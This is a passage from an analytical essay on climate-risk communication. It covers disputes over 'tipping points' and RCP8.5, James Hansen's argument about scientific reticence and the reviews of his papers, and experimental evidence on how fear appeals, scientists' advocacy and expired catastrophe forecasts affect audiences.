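Scientists who study catastrophic warming often speak of tipping points. In December 2024 Robert Kopp of Rutgers University and colleagues criticised the term in *Nature Climate Change*. They argued that it lumps together very different processes and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. They thought the thresholds were too uncertain and abstract to serve as goals for governments. They also said the term leads people to confuse policy targets, such as 1.5°C, with physical limits in the climate. The twelve-year slogan had caused the same confusion.

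Kopp and his co-authors wanted scientists who discuss irreversible changes in ice sheets or ocean currents to name the particular process and describe what it would do. They did not deny that such changes could happen.

A 2022 paper in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay, Timothy Lenton (a co-author of *Climate Endgame*) and others had already defined a climate tipping point as a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system sustains itself. It also estimated thresholds for individual systems, with ranges. This answers the charge of vagueness, at least in the scientific literature. But the estimates also show why the critics wanted more specific words, because a headline saying that two systems have "tipped" doesn't tell readers how quickly each would change. The estimated threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet was 1.5°C, with a range of 0.8°C to 3°C, and the ice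 would take thousands of years to melt. Tropical coral reefs had a similar threshold but could die within about a decade.

A better defence of the term "tipping point" is that it describes a risk standard forecasts miss. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the models behind the emission scenarios are much better at smooth changes than at "real tipping points". If so, dropping the term would make the risk easier to forget. Scientists could keep the concept in their research but talk to the public specifically about Greenland or coral, which would satisfy most of Kopp's objections.

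### What opponents of climate policy did with the criticism

Hausfather and Peters had criticised the label given to RCP8.5, but within a few years opponents of climate policy were using the same criticism against climate regulation. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, published Project 2025, a list of policies for a second Trump administration. It proposed that on its first day the new government stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

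In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that cited RCP8.5 as an example of the previous government's misuse of science. The order, as quoted in *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), states that the scenario's coal use exceeds estimates of recoverable reserves and that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Both points came from the scientific debate, and scientists had indeed given that warning. But the order used it to criticise agencies for assessing a "higher" warming scenario with RCP8.5, which is the use its designers intended.

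The Energy Department followed in July 2025 with a report in which five scientists known for doubting mainstream climate science criticised extreme emission scenarios and argued that aggressive climate policies might do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed withdrawing the finding that federal limits on greenhouse gases depend on. For *Factcheck*, Tandon, Hickman and colleagues (2025) asked scientists, including some whose work the report cited, to check it, and listed more than 100 false or misleading statements. Hausfather and other scientists said the report had misrepresented their research. More than 85 climate scientists jointly reviewed the report and found it unfit for making policy, according to Ars Technica's *Mockery of science* (2025).

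The new scenarios renewed the argument. On 16 May 2026 Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, since it does not create or retire scenarios. Nor was RCP8.5 a forecast. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* (2026) drew on an article by Pielke to argue that the scenario had "misinformed" costly regulations. Science Feedback found other websites calling it "junk science".

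The original critics did not endorse these conclusions. Within days of Trump's post, Hausfather and colleagues wrote that the world's move away from RCP8.5 was a sign of progress and did not undermine climate science. They found it ironic that Trump attacked high-emission scenarios while his government was rolling back climate policy and ordering coal plants to stay open, which is roughly what the new High scenario describes. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie had written that avoiding catastrophe should be a priority. Pielke has criticized climate scientists' handling of RCP8.5 much more harshly than Hausfather has, and his articles have been more useful to opponents of regulation, but that does not make him responsible for what a think tank concludes from them.

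The opponents had a real mistake to point to, because hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual" and the field took about nine years to correct this prominently. Anyone who had relied on those papers had reason to be annoyed. But even after the correction, the world is still on course for about 2.9°C of warming, and the correction doesn't show that this would be harmless. Van Vuuren thought the post might have helped a little, because mainstream journalists then began to explain what the scenarios were for.

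Opponents of climate policy have also used criticism of doomism to argue their case. When Mann complained that President Biden's warnings about 1.5°C fed "doomerism", the Institute for Energy Research, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, replied that the complaint applied equally to Al Gore, James Hansen and Mann himself. It described climate policy as a "futile, costly anti-CO2 crusade".

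Bill Gates, who has put large sums into clean energy, had a similar experience in October 2025. In a memo published before that year's UN climate conference, he rejected a "doomsday view" in which climate change would soon wreck civilisation. He argued that climate change was a serious problem but would not end humanity, and that leaders should give more weight to health and poverty in poor countries. Trump announced that he had won the war on the "Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted being wrong. Gates said Trump had badly misread the memo, which called for continued work on cutting emissions to zero. Mann, who had argued against doomism for years, also criticised the memo. He thought Gates had it backwards, because climate change was among the gravest threats to the poor countries Gates wanted to help.

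## James Hansen and the charge that scientists understate risk

James Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for several decades. His testimony to Congress in 1988 did much to make global warming a public issue, and in 1989 he protested that he was not an alarmist. Since 2007 he has argued that climate scientists usually describe the danger as smaller than they privately believe it to be.

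### The lawyer's question

The argument grew out of a lawsuit that car manufacturers brought against California's air regulator. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) recalled that the manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed with him that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not name one on the spot, although glaciologists had sounded deeply concerned in conversations and correspondence with him.

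Hansen suspected that scientists had learned that speaking up could hurt their standing and funding. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Critics suggested that Mercer's paper was alarmist, and Hansen noticed that they came across as more authoritative than Mercer. He also believed that scientists who preached caution did better at winning grants. The Department of Energy had cancelled funding for his own group after he published a paper in 1981 on the effects of fossil fuels. He thought that scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns", because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

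Hansen's best evidence that scientists were reticent came from a conference in 1989. Participants told a reporter for *Science* that most of them would agree in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They said it bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". But experts can also keep quiet because they don't know. The IPCC's 2007 report left rapid changes in the flow of ice out of its sea level projections, and Richard Alley, one of its lead authors, said "we don't know enough to give an answer". Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed.

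Without those rapid changes, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm this century. Hansen offered an alternative calculation. Suppose that the ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and twice as much in each decade as in the one before:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm by 2095

Half of the 5 metres comes in the last ten years. The result depends almost entirely on how fast the ice loss doubles, and Hansen wrote that he could not prove his choice of ten years was accurate. If the loss doubled every 20 years, the same first centimetre would grow to about 52 cm. Yet he called a rise of several metres within about a century "a near certainty" under business as usual. In a comment thread on RealClimate (2008), a blog run by climate scientists, contributors who thought it reasonable to consider very high rates objected to presenting Hansen's hypothesis as a supported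 theory before anyone had tested it.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, looked for better evidence of reticence by comparing old projections with what had since happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster than any model in the 2007 report predicted. Global temperature had risen roughly as expected. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming result than before accepting a dull one.

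Interviews with scientists gave some idea of how they come to understate risk. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and the hole did not appear. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Arctic ozone later fell to a record low, in the winter of 2010–11. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that the best guesses of scientists who worked on IPCC reports were often more pessimistic than the published ones.

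Political pressure cannot fully explain why scientists understate risk. Brysse and colleagues note that geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer. They think that scientists associate objectivity with restraint, so a dramatic conclusion feels unscientific even when the evidence favours it. Statistical practice also favours caution, since researchers guard more against reporting an effect that isn't real than against missing one that is.

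The evidence for a general bias is thin, as Brysse and colleagues partly acknowledge. They relied on a handful of reviews that drew on overlapping data, and most of the comparisons covered less than two decades. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. Brysse and colleagues also counted carbon dioxide emissions as underestimated, because these had tracked the highest scenarios until the financial crisis of 2008, but emissions have since been well below the top of the range. A writer in the *New York Times* made a much stronger claim, that scientists had got climate change badly wrong. A reviewer in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* answered that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

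We also can't tell from a general bias how far to correct any one number. One of the reviews found that the sea was rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected. If the top of the IPCC's 2007 range was too low by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be 1.06 metres, which is still a fifth of Hansen's.

### The "Ice melt" paper

In *Ice melt, sea level rise and superstorms* (2016), Hansen, Sato and colleagues returned to the doubling calculation and proposed a reason for the melting to accelerate. Meltwater spreads over the polar oceans in a cold, fresh layer that traps warmer water underneath. The warmer water melts the floating edges of the ice sheets, which releases more meltwater. If the loss of ice doubled every 10, 20 or 40 years, the sea would rise by several metres in about 50, 100 or 200 years. The IPCC's high-end figure at the time was about 1 metre by 2100. In the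 paper's climate model, the meltwater also shut down the overturning circulation of the oceans and produced stronger storms.

Like TTAPS in 1983, Hansen went to the press first. Reporters were writing about the draft by 20 July 2015, and he told them he wanted delegates to see it before the Paris climate conference that November, according to NRDC's *When Are We Going Underwater?* Other scientists had a much shorter wait than the nearly eight weeks critics of TTAPS had faced, because the draft went online on 23 July in a journal that conducts its peer review in public. But many news outlets reported the unreviewed draft as a finished paper, and the publicity attracted many commenters. About 20 of the more than 60 comments denied that greenhouse gases warm the planet.

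The first scientists to comment in public disagreed. Mooney (2015), in *James Hansen’s controversial sea level rise paper has now been published online*, quoted Kevin Trenberth of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who saw "way too many assumptions and extrapolations" to take the results seriously except as a prompt for more research. His colleague Greg Holland thought the IPCC's figure was very conservative and that the truth lay "somewhere between IPCC and Jim". In Anchorage Daily News' *Renowned climate scientist projects rapid rise in sea level, more intense storms* (2015), Mann found a compelling case for a West Antarctic collapse, possibly within a century or two, but doubted that the ocean circulation would almost stop.

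The most thorough critic was Peter Thorne, a climate scientist at Maynooth University in Ireland and one of the journal's four referees. Thorne (2015), in *Interactive comment on “Ice melt, sea level rise and superstorms”*, described the argument as a long chain in which each link was plausible but uncertain. If such a chain had five links, each with an 80% chance of holding, the conclusion would have only about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). He wanted the group to repeat the result with at least one other model, and he quoted Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

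Thorne also objected to how Hansen's group had arrived at the sea level figure. They had added fresh water to the model at a rate they chose, to find out how it would affect the oceans and the weather. In *On Hansen et al*, Thorne (2016) compared this to adding one swimming pool of water today, two tomorrow and four the next day. The rise of several metres was therefore an input to the model rather than a result, and he thought it "at best unfortunate" to call it a prediction.

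Hansen (2016), in *Dangerous Scientific Reticence*, replied that the melt rates were realistic because the sea had risen by several metres a century many times in the Earth's history, when the natural causes of warming were much weaker than today's human ones. Thorne answered that the known surges had mostly come from ice sheets in North America and Eurasia, which have since vanished and were much less stable than those of Greenland and Antarctica. Hansen's group had evidence of a rapid rise about 120,000 years ago, when there was less ice to melt than now, but that evidence depended on disputed readings of the geological record. For example, the group thought storms had thrown huge boulders on to a cliff in the Bahamas, while Thorne considered a tsunami at least as likely.

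Critics can exaggerate too. Thorne told Megan Darby of the news site Climate Home that the outcome in the paper was "marginally more likely" than buying a winning Euromillions lottery ticket. He gave no calculation, and in his review he had written that it would be foolish to discount the possibility out of hand.

### The word "dangerous"

The draft's title called 2°C of warming "highly dangerous". Referees objected, and Hansen offered to drop "highly" but resisted any further change. He asked the editor to imagine a dark street known for robberies, with several men loitering in it. Someone can conclude that the street is dangerous, and decide not to walk there, without being certain of a mugging. He accused climate scientists of "self-censorship" in their warnings to the public.

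The editor insisted on the wording "could be dangerous". Hansen gave in, partly because he needed a published paper for a lawsuit in which he and 21 young people were demanding stronger climate policy from the US government. He complained that anyone could reach the editor's version of the conclusion "with little or no research".

He was right that danger does not require certainty, and the analogy expresses Szilard's kind of caution well. But in the analogy, the police have already recorded the robberies, while the referees were disputing the corresponding part of his evidence. Thorne supported the change of title even though he agreed that nobody should regard 2°C as safe. He thought that a title should describe what a paper has shown, and that one paper could not settle how much warming is dangerous.

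### "Global warming in the pipeline"

Hansen's next major warning was about temperature. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount by which the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. Hansen had long put it at 3°C, which was also the IPCC's best estimate in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. In "Global warming in the pipeline", published in November 2023, he and his co-authors raised the estimate to 4.8°C. They compared the last ice age with the warmer period after it and inferred that the Earth warms by 1.2°C for each extra watt per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre, which gives 4.8°C.

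They also expected warming to speed up. Sulphur pollution from dirty fuel forms particles that reflect sunlight, which offsets part of the warming the fuel causes. As the air gets cleaner, this offset shrinks. Hansen calls this a "Faustian bargain". His group estimated that the planet had warmed by 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010 and would warm by at least 0.27°C per decade after that. According to a press report in Skeptical Science's *2023 SkS Weekly Climate Change & Global Warming News Roundup #44* (2023), warming would reach 1.5°C in the 2020s and 2°C by 2050. The report quoted Hansen as saying that "we would be damned fools and bad scientists" not to expect an acceleration.

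Mann (2023) disagreed, writing that surface warming had continued at "a remarkably constant rate" for decades and that no statistically supportable evidence showed it had sped up. He added that the IPCC's models had predicted the warming accurately and that "the truth, once again, is bad enough". Hansen's group responded in December with *"A Miracle Will Occur" Is Not Sensible Climate Policy*, which OKIsItJustMe (2023) reposted on an internet forum. They wrote that some people would say the acceleration was already apparent.

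Their disagreement was smaller than it sounded. In a 2024 RealClimate post, Gavin Schmidt, Hansen's successor at the Goddard Institute, compared Hansen's projected warming trend with those of current climate models and found it in the middle of their range. He wrote that everyone should expect warming to accelerate. Scientists differed over whether they could detect the acceleration yet. Detecting it is difficult because an increase in the warming rate from 0.18 to 0.27°C per decade adds only 0.09°C after ten years, and a strong El Niño can change a single year's temperature by more than that.

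The high sensitivity was the more unusual claim, and Mann's critique did not address it. *Hansen’s latest overheated global warming claims are based on poor science* (2023), a hostile post on climatologist Judith Curry's blog, pointed this out and attributed the paper's direst predictions to the new estimate. An acceleration in warming would not confirm the 4.8°C figure, because it could come either from a more sensitive climate or from pollution that had been hiding more warming than scientists thought.

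### The 2025 paper and the Atlantic

In February 2025 Hansen and his colleagues published "Global Warming Has Accelerated" in the journal *Environment*. They now put climate sensitivity at about 4.5°C and attribute much of the record heat of 2023 and 2024 to a 2020 rule that cut the sulphur in ships' fuel.

Hansen and his colleagues made their most alarming forecast about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. They expected it to shut down within 20 to 30 years unless the world acted to reduce warming. The IPCC had concluded in 2021 that the circulation would very probably weaken this century, but it had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

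Zeke Hausfather, who had criticised the misuse of RCP8.5, told the *Guardian* that Hansen's estimates were at the high end but that nobody could confidently call them wrong. He considered them closer to a worst case. Mann and Hotez complain that Hansen mixes up policy and physics. That fits his claim that the 2°C target is dead, but his forecast for the Atlantic has to be answered on the physics.

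### What later evidence supports

Research on the rate of warming has moved towards Hansen's view. In 2024 a statistical study led by Claudie Beaulieu still found no detectable surge in the temperature record. A 2025 analysis by Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf, which removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the Sun, found a significant acceleration since about 2015. An annual update of the IPCC's main indicators, led by Piers Forster, estimated that human activity warmed the planet by 0.27°C per decade between 2015 and 2024, the same as Hansen's minimum. His forecast of 1.5°C in the 2020s also looks sound, because the average for 2023–25 was just above that level. Scientists still dispute how much of the speed-up comes from cleaner shipping.

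| | Hansen's claim | Mainstream estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of warming | At least 0.27°C per decade after 2010 | Similar, in the middle of the models' range | About 0.27°C per decade for 2015–24 |
| Climate sensitivity | 4.8°C, later 4.5°C | 3°C, likely 2.5–4°C | Not settled |
| Sea level | Several metres in 50 to 200 years | 0.28–1.01 m by 2100, with nearly 2 m possible | Ice loss has not doubled in ten years |
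| Atlantic circulation | Shutdown by about 2045–55 | Weakening, with no abrupt collapse before 2100 | Little support for so early a date |

The sea-level record so far does not support the fastest of Hansen's doubling times. In 2007 he put the ice sheets' contribution at close to 1 mm a year. A compilation of satellite measurements published in 2023 by IMBIE, an international group of ice researchers, gave about the same rate for 2016–2020. A ten-year doubling time would have brought it to about 2 mm by then. But the 2007 figure was rough, and a 40-year doubling time would barely show yet. The IPCC has also become less reticent. Its 2021 report included an unlikely case, with very high emissions and unstable ice, in which the sea rises by nearly 2 metres by 2100. Those emissions now look implausible, which also weakens Hansen's 2007 warning, because he assumed business as usual.

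A 2025 study in *Nature* led by Jonathan Baker tested the Atlantic circulation in 34 climate models under extreme warming and extreme additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not collapse this century in any of them. Critics of such models suspect that they make the circulation too stable. Another 2025 study found shutdowns after 2100 in high-emission simulations extended past the usual end date. An eventual shutdown is therefore a serious possibility, but many decades later than Hansen expects.

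### A colleague's treatment

Scientists criticised Hansen in much the same terms as they later criticised Wallace-Wells, but he got a longer hearing. *Another Reviewer Weighs in on Hansen Paper* (2015) quotes David Archer's referee report, in which he called the draft a "masterwork of scholarly synthesis". In December 2015 the editor asked Hansen and his colleagues for major revisions, and Hansen gave an invited talk on reticence at a large geoscience meeting in San Francisco. The journal then published the paper and labelled it a highlight. Bendell, by contrast, withdrew his paper when reviewers asked for major changes and published it through his own institute.

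Some of this was due to Hansen's standing. In 2007 a news article on BioEd Online credited him with "flawless credentials" while reporting that his impatience with caution dismayed other scientists. Hansen also gave critics much more to examine. They could ask for another model run or a different water temperature, whereas Hallam offered no model for his claim of six billion deaths. The response also depended on the critic. Archer, who admired Hansen's draft, was among those who defended Wallace-Wells two years later. Mann said in 2015 that Hansen's group had started "an absolutely critical discussion", but ten years later he and Hotez named Hansen in their attack on soft doomism.

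The Dutch climate scientist Sybren Drijfhout and his colleagues advised Hansen's group not to call something dangerous if it was unlikely to happen this century. Hansen replied that "the Dutch can migrate to Switzerland, after all". Thorne called the tone unprofessional and said he would expect it from his children. He thought that leading scientists like Hansen should set an example, and that Hansen's group had answered many careful reviews with essays on policy. He also suggested that such quarrels help explain why so many of his colleagues stay out of public debate, which is a simpler reason for reticence than the ones Hansen had given.

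## What alarming messages do to their audiences

Michael Mann and Jim Skea warned that messages of doom make people give up, while Roger Hallam said that people go through despair and then act. None of them had run an experiment. Psychologists have tested frightening messages many times, mostly about health and sometimes about climate change. Other researchers have studied whether scientists lose credibility when they campaign.

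### Frightening messages about health

Most of the evidence concerns "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study measured the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a fear appeal and of a comparison group.

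On average, the fear appeals moved people towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of the three outcomes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called this effect small, according to Medical Xpress (2015). She thought that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

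Many psychologists believe that frightening messages work only if they include an "efficacy statement", which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, which predicts that fear appeals backfire without an efficacy statement, and a weak version, which predicts only that they work less well. They found support for the weak version and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. They also found no support for the theory that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones because people shut them out.

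A much smaller 2013 meta-analysis of six studies found that describing a threat had an effect only when people felt able to do something about it, and even then the effect was limited, according to University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*. The two analyses differ on how well fear works without an efficacy statement, but both suggest that campaigners should include one.

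Mann's statement in 2017 that "fear does not motivate" is therefore too sweeping. But the health studies don't show that frightening people about the climate will work equally well. Fear appeals had a larger effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a habit such as exercise. Cutting emissions to zero is more like a habit, because it takes decades. A leaflet about breast cancer can also recommend something a woman can do herself, such as going for a screening, but no reader can save an ice sheet by acting alone.

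The health studies are even less informative about doomism, because a fear appeal always recommends some action. Even the messages without an efficacy statement recommended acting, though they didn't include reassurance that it would help. Saying that collapse is inevitable implies that nothing will help, so the lack of any backfire in the health studies doesn't show that doomist messages are harmless.

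Researchers also know more about what people think after a frightening message than about what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

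### Early experiments on climate messages

Climate researchers were already sceptical of using fear before the large meta-analysis appeared. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reported two studies of how people respond to images and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally did little to make people feel personally involved. Unthreatening images related to everyday life did better. These studies are good evidence about feelings of engagement, but someone can feel little personal connection to a melting glacier and still vote for a carbon tax.

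*Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, is often cited as evidence that dire warnings backfire. They reasoned that many people need to believe the world is just, orderly and stable, and protect that belief by doubting news of a coming catastrophe. In their experiments, people who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after a dire message that offered no solution, but less sceptical after one that offered solutions.

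Feinberg and Willer's study is closer to a test of doomism than the health studies are, because one of its messages offered no solution. But they found that this message led to denial, whereas Mann's complaint is that people accept the bad news and lose heart. A campaigner would need a different remedy for each problem.

Both experiments were also small. One used 97 Berkeley undergraduates (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*), and the other used 45 people recruited online in 15 American cities (Scientific American, *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*). If each experiment compared two groups of equal size, and the true difference between them was 0.29 standard deviations, the average in the health studies, the larger experiment had about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result and the smaller one about 16%.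 Showing that the effect depends on belief in a just world takes even more people than detecting the effect itself.

Feinberg and Willer later acknowledged the problem in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which described the original studies as underpowered and said their validity needed to be reassessed. The paper proposed replications with 6,860 participants, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments combined. The 2011 result suggests an interesting hypothesis, but it is too weak to support general advice against dire messages.

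### The experiment in 63 countries

A later and much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to provoke negative emotions.

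Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could choose to do a dull task, searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant one tree for each page a participant completed.

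| Outcome | Average effect of the gloomy message | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Little or none (no message added more than 2.3 points out of 100) | No backfire reported |
| Support for climate policies | Little or none (no message added more than 2.6 points out of 100) | Support fell among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share information | 12.1% higher than in the control group | Higher even among sceptics |
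| Trees planted | Fewer than in the control group | Fewer at all levels of belief |

The gloomy message increased sharing more than any of the other ten did. This partly supports the journalist David Roberts, who argued that experiments on individuals miss the social side of political change. People who share information may influence others outside the study. But the experiment recorded only what people said they would share, not what happened afterwards. The information was also a practical tip, that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The experiment therefore did not test whether alarmed people would share the gloomy message itself.

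Fatigue may explain the tree-planting result, which otherwise seems to support Mann. The messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through, so people may have had less time or patience left. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 approaches increased tree planting. The gloomy message was not one of the five, and some approaches still appeared to reduce planting. The adjustment was exploratory, so it can't show how much of the original effect came from fatigue.

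Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest helplessness as another explanation. People who have just read about a planetary disaster might think that planting a few trees is pointless. That would be a reasonable judgement, and they could make it without giving up on politics. None of the four outcomes measured whether people thought it was too late to act, so the experiment could not distinguish hopelessness from boredom.

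The fall in policy support is more worrying for campaigners who use gloomy messages, because it occurred among sceptics, the people they most need to persuade. But this finding depends on estimates of participants' earlier beliefs, which the researchers did not measure directly. Sceptics were also a small part of the sample, in which belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, the paper describing the data, gives the collection dates as July 2022 to July 2023, so many participants had probably already heard years of alarming news. One more gloomy message might have little effect on them either way.

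Together, these studies give little support to the claim that alarming messages generally demoralise people. They suggest that frightening content gets attention and makes people willing to share information, but changes beliefs only slightly and may not lead people to do tasks that take effort. The narrower claim, that people stop trying once they believe it is too late, could still be true. Testing it would require an experiment that varies how hopeless a message is, keeps the danger it describes the same, and follows people for months.

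### What scientists lose by campaigning

Critics also say that alarming messages damage the credibility of science. Most experiments on credibility have tested the related question of whether people trust scientists less for taking sides on policy.

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran one of these experiments in the summer of 2014. As a co-author describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The post took one of six forms:

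- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and effects of climate change
- the pros and cons of different policies
- a general call for action
- support for limiting carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations
- support for building more nuclear power stations

Only the post recommending nuclear power reduced Wilson's credibility, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the publisher's announcement of the results. The announcement suggests that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because limiting emissions from coal is also a specific policy, and the post about it didn't reduce Wilson's credibility. People may have disliked nuclear power, or been surprised to hear a climate scientist recommend it.

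If the researchers divided the participants evenly, about 200 people saw each post. With groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. Reactions to a single post are also weak evidence of how people would judge a scientist who campaigns for years, as Hansen and Sagan did. The results suggest that a scientist can describe the risks of climate change without losing much credibility, but because Wilson never exaggerated, they don't show what happens when a scientist overstates them.

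According to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for a large American experiment, a 2020 study by Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they were doing. The plan also says there is little evidence about how to increase such trust.

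*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) found a larger loss of credibility when scientists revealed their politics. The researchers examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. About 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of scientists, with political views based on real tweets, and asked how credible each scientist was.

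| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

A repeat of the experiment with another 2,000 people produced the same main results. Those results are averages, and responses differed by party. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists and were harsher on Democratic ones. A scientist who campaigns may therefore lose the trust of the people who most need persuading, while keeping the trust of those who already agree.

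Avoiding open partisanship only partly solves the problem. In another experiment with invented economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that some people rated an economist less credible just for sharing research on a politically sensitive subject. Republicans did so when the research did not fit their views. Sagan's critics used his support for disarmament to dismiss nuclear winter, and these results suggest that many readers would do the same. They also suggest that some conservatives would have distrusted the finding even if Sagan had never mentioned disarmament.

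### Expired forecasts

The most direct evidence on the claim that failed forecasts make people distrust a field comes from *Apocalypse now?* (2021), a review of climate catastrophe forecasts by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 79 forecasts made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of these (61%) had passed their dates without the predicted catastrophe, according to the university's announcement, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

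Forecasters kept placing the catastrophe about equally far in the future. The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put it an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years ahead. Roger Hallam's two predictions of collapse follow the same pattern. About 43% of the 79 forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Rode singled out the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, who had also warned of nuclear winter, for describing his predictions of environmental collapse as nearly certain.

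The count is a fair criticism of people who gave a date and left out the uncertainty. It is a poor measure of how accurate warnings are, because nobody would be around to record a truly apocalyptic forecast that came true, so the list can contain only failed forecasts and ones whose dates haven't arrived. It also doesn't show that people who gave catastrophe a small chance were wrong. If all 48 forecasters had correctly put the chance at 1%, and the chances were independent, the probability that all 48 dates would pass without catastrophe would have been 62% (0.99⁴⁸).

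Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in fewer than half of theirs. But forecasts that mentioned no uncertainty produced more search results online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Another possible explanation is that famous people hedge less and get more coverage whatever they say. In either case, the forecasts people are most likely to remember often come from non-scientists.

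Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts undermine trust in climate science, and Fischbeck compares the failures to crying wolf. But they counted forecasts and search results, and did not measure trust. Kotcher's experiment and the one by Alabrese and colleagues don't test the claim either, because neither showed people a scientist whose forecast had failed.

The 63-country experiment is weak evidence that the damage has not been great. Most of the forecasts Rode and Fischbeck collected had expired before the experiment began, yet average belief in climate change was very high and varied little between countries. But people can believe in climate change without trusting climate scientists, and we don't know how strong their belief would have been without the failed forecasts.

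Researchers would have a good opportunity to measure trust directly by interviewing the same people before and after the end of 2030, which many people associate with the twelve-year deadline. They would need to ask in advance what each person expected to happen by then, because someone who understood 2030 as an emissions target would have no failed prediction to react to.

### Experts as an audience

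Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public. This seriously limits the studies' use for understanding expert backlash, because the experts in these disputes had much more to judge than a biography and a Facebook post. Peter Thorne, for example, had examined how Hansen's group set up its model. And while a member of the public can stop listening to a scientist who exaggerates, experts may also worry about their own reputations when a colleague does so.

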